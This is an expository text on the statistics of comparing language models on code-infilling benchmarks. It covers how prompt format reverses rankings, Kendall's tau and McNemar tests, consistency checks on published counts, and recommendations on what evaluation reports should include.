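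A large spread in scores across prompts doesn't always change the ranking. If a better prompt gave every model ten more points, the order would stay the same. Two models change places only when the trailing model's gain exceeds the leader's by more than the original gap. With written instructions, DeepSeek-V3-0324 (a later release of DeepSeek-V3) trails Claude 3.5 Haiku by 2.6 points. Search-and-replace adds 13.5 points to DeepSeek's score and 7.4 to Haiku's, which puts DeepSeek 3.5 points ahead.

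Kendall's rank correlation, τ, summarizes these changes for a whole list of models. The evaluator takes every pair of models and counts the number D whose order differs between the two prompts. With n models and no ties, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and

τ = 1 − 2D / [n(n − 1)/2]

τ is 1 if no pair reverses, 0 if half do, and −1 if all do. A τ of 0.5 means that one pair in four reverses.

McNemar's test compares two models on the same problems, with one prompt for each. Problems that both models solve, or both fail, don't help to separate them. The test uses only n₁₀, the number that the first model alone solves, and n₀₁, the number that the second alone solves. If the models were equally good, each of these problems would be as likely to fall on one side as the other. Chang and colleagues use this version of the statistic:

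χ² = (|n₁₀ − n₀₁| − 1)² / (n₁₀ + n₀₁)

If the two models were equally good, the test statistic would exceed 3.84 less than about 5% of the time. The test accounts only for chance in which problems were chosen, so model A can beat model B with very high significance on one prompt and lose to it just as clearly on another.

Many benchmark studies don't test whether their results could be due to chance. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

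### Fifteen chat models on two prompts

The table ranks the 15 non-reasoning chat models that Zhang and colleagues tested, leaving out SRI-Coder because they had trained it on one of the two formats. The scores are SAFIM averages in percent, and the score for written instructions is the best of three wordings.

| Chat model | Written instructions | Rank | Search-and-replace | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
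| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72.0 | 1 | 74.4 | 1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 69.6 | 2 | 73.8 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 63.4 | 3 | 70.8 | 6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.2 | 4 | 70.9 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62.8 | 5 | 19.8 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.7 | 6 | 68.3 | 7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 61.0 | 7 | 58.3 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 60.8 | 8 | 74.3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60.0 | 9 | 73.7 | 4 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 59.8 | 10 | 67.0 | 9 |
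| GPT-4.1 | 58.0 | 11 | 67.5 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro Flash | 54.0 | 12 | 37.8 | 14 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 53.4 | 13 | 63.4 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 38.5 | 14 | 54.4 | 12 |
| GPT-4o mini | 21.3 | 15 | 38.2 | 13 |

Of the 105 pairs, 27 reverse, so τ is 1 − 54/105, or 0.49. Eighteen of the reversals involve Gemini models. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash leads GPT-4o mini by 41.5 points with written instructions but trails it by 18.4 with search-and-replace. Since the Gemini models often break the search-and-replace format, most of their reversals probably reflect format errors. Without these models, 9 of 66 pairs reverse and τ rises to 0.73. An evaluator who leaves models out should report both figures, because dropping the least stable models makes any ranking look more stable.

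Seven of the nine remaining reversals involve DeepSeek-V3 or its later release. The other two are between models that nearly tie. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are never more than 0.2 points apart, and the November GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 never more than 1.8.

The standard error of the difference between two of these averages is about one point if the scores are independent, mainly because the 310 library calls make up a quarter of each average. A gap of more than two points is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. In five of the nine reversals, the gap exceeds two points on both prompts. All five are between a Claude 3.5 or 3.7 model and one of the two DeepSeek models, so which model looks better in these pairs depends on the prompt.

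The value of τ also depends on which models are on the list. GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B are so far behind the other non-Gemini models that they keep the same places under both prompts. Without these two, the same nine reversals occur among only 45 pairs, and τ falls to 0.60. Adding weak models to a comparison can therefore raise τ without making the order of the strong ones more reliable.

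The result also depends on how the benchmark's categories are weighted. If every gap in SAFIM's three original categories counts equally, 14 of the 66 pairs reverse and τ is 0.58. Claude 4 Sonnet also loses first place to DeepSeek-V3-0324, which it leads by 13.5 points with written instructions but trails by 0.6 with search-and-replace. The 0.6-point deficit is only a little more than one standard error, so chance could explain the change of leader, but not the loss of a 13.5-point lead.

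Rankings can correlate highly and still disagree about first place. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) ranked 20 prompts instead of models, repeating the ranking on different samples of questions. For Qwen2.5-7B on five samples of 200 MMLU questions, the rankings had an average Spearman's ρ (another rank correlation, based on how far each item moves) of 0.86, but four different prompts came first. An evaluator who wants to name a best model should therefore report how often each model comes first, as well as τ.

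### A base model and its chat version

With only two models, τ is either 1 or −1, so the size and direction of the gap between their scores are more informative. On SAFIM, Chang and colleagues found that the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B leads its chat version by 12.3 points when both get FIM tokens. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the base version leads by 19.1 points when the chat version gets search-and-replace and by 35.5 points when the chat version gets written instructions.

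The order stays the same with every prompt, but the lead nearly triples. These results support the claim that the base model fills SAFIM's gaps better than the chat version does with any of the three prompts. The lead varies too much to give a single figure for how much post-training lowered performance.

Chang and colleagues' counts make it possible to test the 12.3-point lead for luck. The base model alone solved 2,823 problems and the chat model alone solved 643, so χ² is 2,179²/3,466, or about 1,370. The same counts give the standard error of the difference, where n is the number of problems:

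√(n₁₀ + n₀₁ − (n₁₀ − n₀₁)²/n) / n

This comes to 0.32 points, which gives a 95% interval of 11.7 to 12.9. Treating the two scores as independent would give 0.51 points, so pairing the answers makes the comparison more precise.

That interval is still too narrow, because nearly all the gaps come from 490 programming questions, about 36 gaps per question. In the extreme case, where all the gaps from one question behaved identically, the standard error would be six times as large, about 1.9 points, and the lead would still be more than six standard errors. For closer results, the evaluator can resample whole questions instead of single gaps, or fit a generalized linear mixed model, which can estimate how much of the variation comes from the questions. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, illustrates mixed models in its AI 800-3 report with data from 22 frontier AI models,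 and concludes that they often measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

Comparing leads from different studies is riskier. The two teams' scores agree for the 32-billion-parameter base model, but Chang and colleagues' base scores are lower by 6.4, 10.9 and 2.8 points at 1.5, 7 and 14 billion. The models, the benchmark and the kind of prompt were the same, so some other part of the set-up must have differed. The match at 32 billion may be a coincidence. Ulurmak and Kurban avoided comparing numbers across papers when differences in method changed what the numbers measured.

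Each lead comes from a single study, so this problem doesn't cast doubt on the order of the two models. It does weaken any comparison between the chat model's prompts. The chat model scores 6.8 points higher with FIM tokens than with search-and-replace, but the teams' scores for the 7-billion-parameter base model differ by more than that. Showing that FIM tokens suit this chat model better would require running both prompts on the same set-up.

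The order is mostly the same on other benchmarks. On RepoEval, the base model's exact match is 51.6%, compared with 44.8% for the chat model with search-and-replace and 31.1% with written instructions. On CrossCodeLongEval, the figures are 36.8%, 25.9% and 20.4%. The base model also leads on CrossCodeEval, HumanEval Infilling and the ClassEval lines. The chat model leads only on ExecRepoBench, where the base model's outputs probably continued past the gap.

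### Checking the counts against the scores

Problems that both models solve add equally to both scores. The difference between the scores must therefore equal the difference between the paired counts, divided by the number of problems:

base score − chat score = (n₁₀ − n₀₁) / n

Readers can check this from published tables in a few minutes. These are Chang and colleagues' results on the 1,033 gaps of HumanEval Infilling, where a positive lead means the base model is ahead.

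| Model | Base alone solved | Chat alone solved | Lead from counts | Lead from scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 39 | 231 | −18.6 | −18.6 |
| Qwen 7B | 106 | 39 | 6.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen 14B | 200 | 10 | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| Qwen 32B | 44 | 16 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek 1.3B | 48 | 103 | −5.3 | 37.9 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | 37 | 81 | −4.3 | 20.8 |
| DeepSeek 33B | 54 | 71 | −1.6 | −2.6 |

The scores and counts agree for three of the four Qwen models. For DeepSeek 1.3B, the base model leads by 37.9 points according to the scores, but the chat model leads by 5.3 points according to the counts. They can't both be right for the same set of outputs. If the counts and the base model's score of 62.0 are correct, the chat model scored 67.3, not the published 24.1. DeepSeek 6.7B has the same problem, and the figures for Qwen 7B and DeepSeek 33B disagree by smaller amounts.

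The significance test didn't reveal the conflict. For DeepSeek 1.3B, the paper marks a χ² of 19.3 as significant but doesn't give a direction. A reader would naturally take this as confirmation that the chat model did worse, although the underlying counts favor the chat model. The two sets of figures may come from different runs, or from outputs that the team cleaned differently.

The other infilling results hold up much better. All seven models pass the check on the ClassEval lines. On SAFIM, the Qwen figures agree to within 0.05 points and the DeepSeek figures to within 0.3, 2.1 and 0.4, differences that are small compared with drops of 21, 37 and 53 points. Passing the check doesn't prove that an experiment was fair, because a badly formatted prompt would lower the counts and the scores together.

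### How much of the instability comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the prompt sensitivity reported in earlier studies comes from rigid scoring, which takes the most probable answer option or extracts an answer with fixed rules. They tested seven chat models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and compared these methods with a judge, a second language model that decided whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer.

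Under rigid scoring, changing the option labels from letters to numbers completely reversed the ranking of four open models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points, compared with 0.5 points when the judge scored the answers. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between the four models' rankings from different templates, under both kinds of scoring.

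| Benchmark | Rigid scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

Careful scoring rules can work as well as a judge. On a mathematics benchmark where the rules recognized equivalent expressions, the correlation across models was 0.96 with either method. This supports the argument that the earlier methods were too crude.

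But better scoring didn't make every ranking stable. With four models, swapping two neighbors lowers ρ from 1 to 0.8, so the average of 0.50 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, means the templates still disagreed substantially. Adding the three company models raises the average to 0.90, probably because they are easy to tell apart from the open ones. Rankings of closely matched models still depended on the prompt, and evaluators need a reliable test most when models are close.

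The answers also changed between templates. Human annotators checked one model's replies to 50 questions from each benchmark. For 73% of the questions, the model was right with all 12 templates or wrong with all 12. On GPQA Diamond, the figure was only 52%. Hua and colleagues take this as evidence of stability. That is partly fair, because a single different result out of 12 breaks the agreement, and changes in opposite directions cancel in the average. Still, for about a quarter of the questions, whether the model was right depended on the template.

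The multiple-choice comparison also changed how the model answered, as well as how its answers were scored. The rigid method used the probabilities of the answer options, while the judge scored a reply the model wrote. Some of the improvement may come from letting the model write its answer.

The argument applies less directly to filling gaps in code. Hua and colleagues tested no base models, and their templates were variations on ordinary requests, a smaller change than switching between FIM tokens and written instructions. Most SAFIM scores come from running tests, so correct code can pass however it is written. Yet in Gong and colleagues' experiment, CodeLlama-13B and InCoder-6B ranked in opposite orders under the PSM and SPM prompts even after trimming, so rigid scoring is unlikely to explain that reversal.

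Tests can also be rigid, because lost indentation or a repeated line can make a good answer fail. Evaluators could take a sample of replies from both prompts, repair the format errors by hand, as in the pilot, and rescore them. This would show whether a particular reversal comes from the format or from the quality of the code.

### What to report

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on NIST's draft AI 800-2. According to the guide, evaluators should always score outputs by the same criteria, but whether they should use the same prompts depends on the goal. A fixed prompt is suitable for testing that prompt, but testing what a model can do requires a prompt that works well for that model.

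This supports giving a base model and its chat version different prompts but the same tests. Identical scoring rules aren't always enough for a fair comparison, though, because the same trimming can help one kind of model more than another.

The guide suggests using 70–80% of the problems to tune the prompts and other settings and 20–30% for the final score, but says the number of problems matters more than the percentage. This split leaves too few problems for scoring when the tuning is only a choice among a handful of prompts. On HumanEval Infilling, only 207 to 310 problems would remain, and the standard error of the difference between two scores near 50% would be four to five points. Reversing the split would reduce the standard error to about 2.5 points.

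A report on a comparison should include:

- the question, the prompt policy and the list of candidate prompts, all fixed before the main run
- each model's exact checkpoint, the company or software that served it, and the version of the evaluation code
- one complete prompt for every model and format, exactly as the model received it
- any differences in the information that the formats contain, and the limits on context and output
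- the number of prompts tried for each model, including discarded ones, and the problems used to choose between them
- the decoding settings, stop tokens, and rules for extracting and trimming answers
- raw and trimmed scores for every combination of model and prompt, with the share of format errors and of replies that reached the output limit
- n₁₀, n₀₁ and n for each important pair, with the signed difference and its 95% interval
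- each model's spread across prompts, and τ between prompts, with the list of models and the weight of each category
- the full outputs, so that other people can score them again

The guide also recommends checking results on a small sample against scores from the developer or other evaluators before the main run. A large discrepancy can reveal a faulty chat template or a badly served model.

### When to call a ranking unresolved

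A reasonable rule is to rank model A above model B only if A leads with every prompt, or pairing of prompts, on the agreed list, and the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero each time. Otherwise, the evaluator should call the order unresolved, even if A has the higher average.

The rule depends on a sensible list of prompts, since one terrible prompt could leave almost any ranking unresolved. Every prompt should be one that somebody might reasonably use with that model. If a model breaks a prompt's format too often in the pilot, the evaluator can also drop that prompt for that model, provided the limit, say 10% of replies, was set beforehand. Such a limit would probably exclude Gemini 2.0 Flash's search-and-replace score.

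The rule orders 45 of the 66 pairs among the 12 non-Gemini models above, using a two-point margin in place of the paired interval. Of the other 21 pairs, nine reverse order between prompts and 12 are too close on at least one prompt. The rule can't order the four models that score highest with search-and-replace (Claude 4 Sonnet, Qwen3-Coder and the two DeepSeek-V3 models), but it does put Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-Coder above the three other Claude models. Reporting these pairwise results is more accurate than numbering the models from 1 to 12.

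An evaluator sometimes has to choose a model even when the ranking changes with the prompt. Du and colleagues propose picking the option with the highest lower confidence bound, which is its average score minus a penalty for how much the score varies. In their tests on choosing prompts, this rule gave higher accuracy than picking the highest average in 6 of 18 settings, lower accuracy in 4 and the same in 8. It is a cautious way to break a tie, but the model it picks may not be the better one.

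Even a resolved order has been shown only for the prompts tested. If those prompts are a random sample of the prompts people might use, and none of the k tested reverses the order, the share of all such prompts that would reverse it could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/k) at 95% confidence. This limit is 45% for five prompts, 22% for 12 and 10% for 30. Hand-picked prompts aren't a random sample, so these limits may be too low for them. The evaluator should name the prompts whenever they state the ranking.
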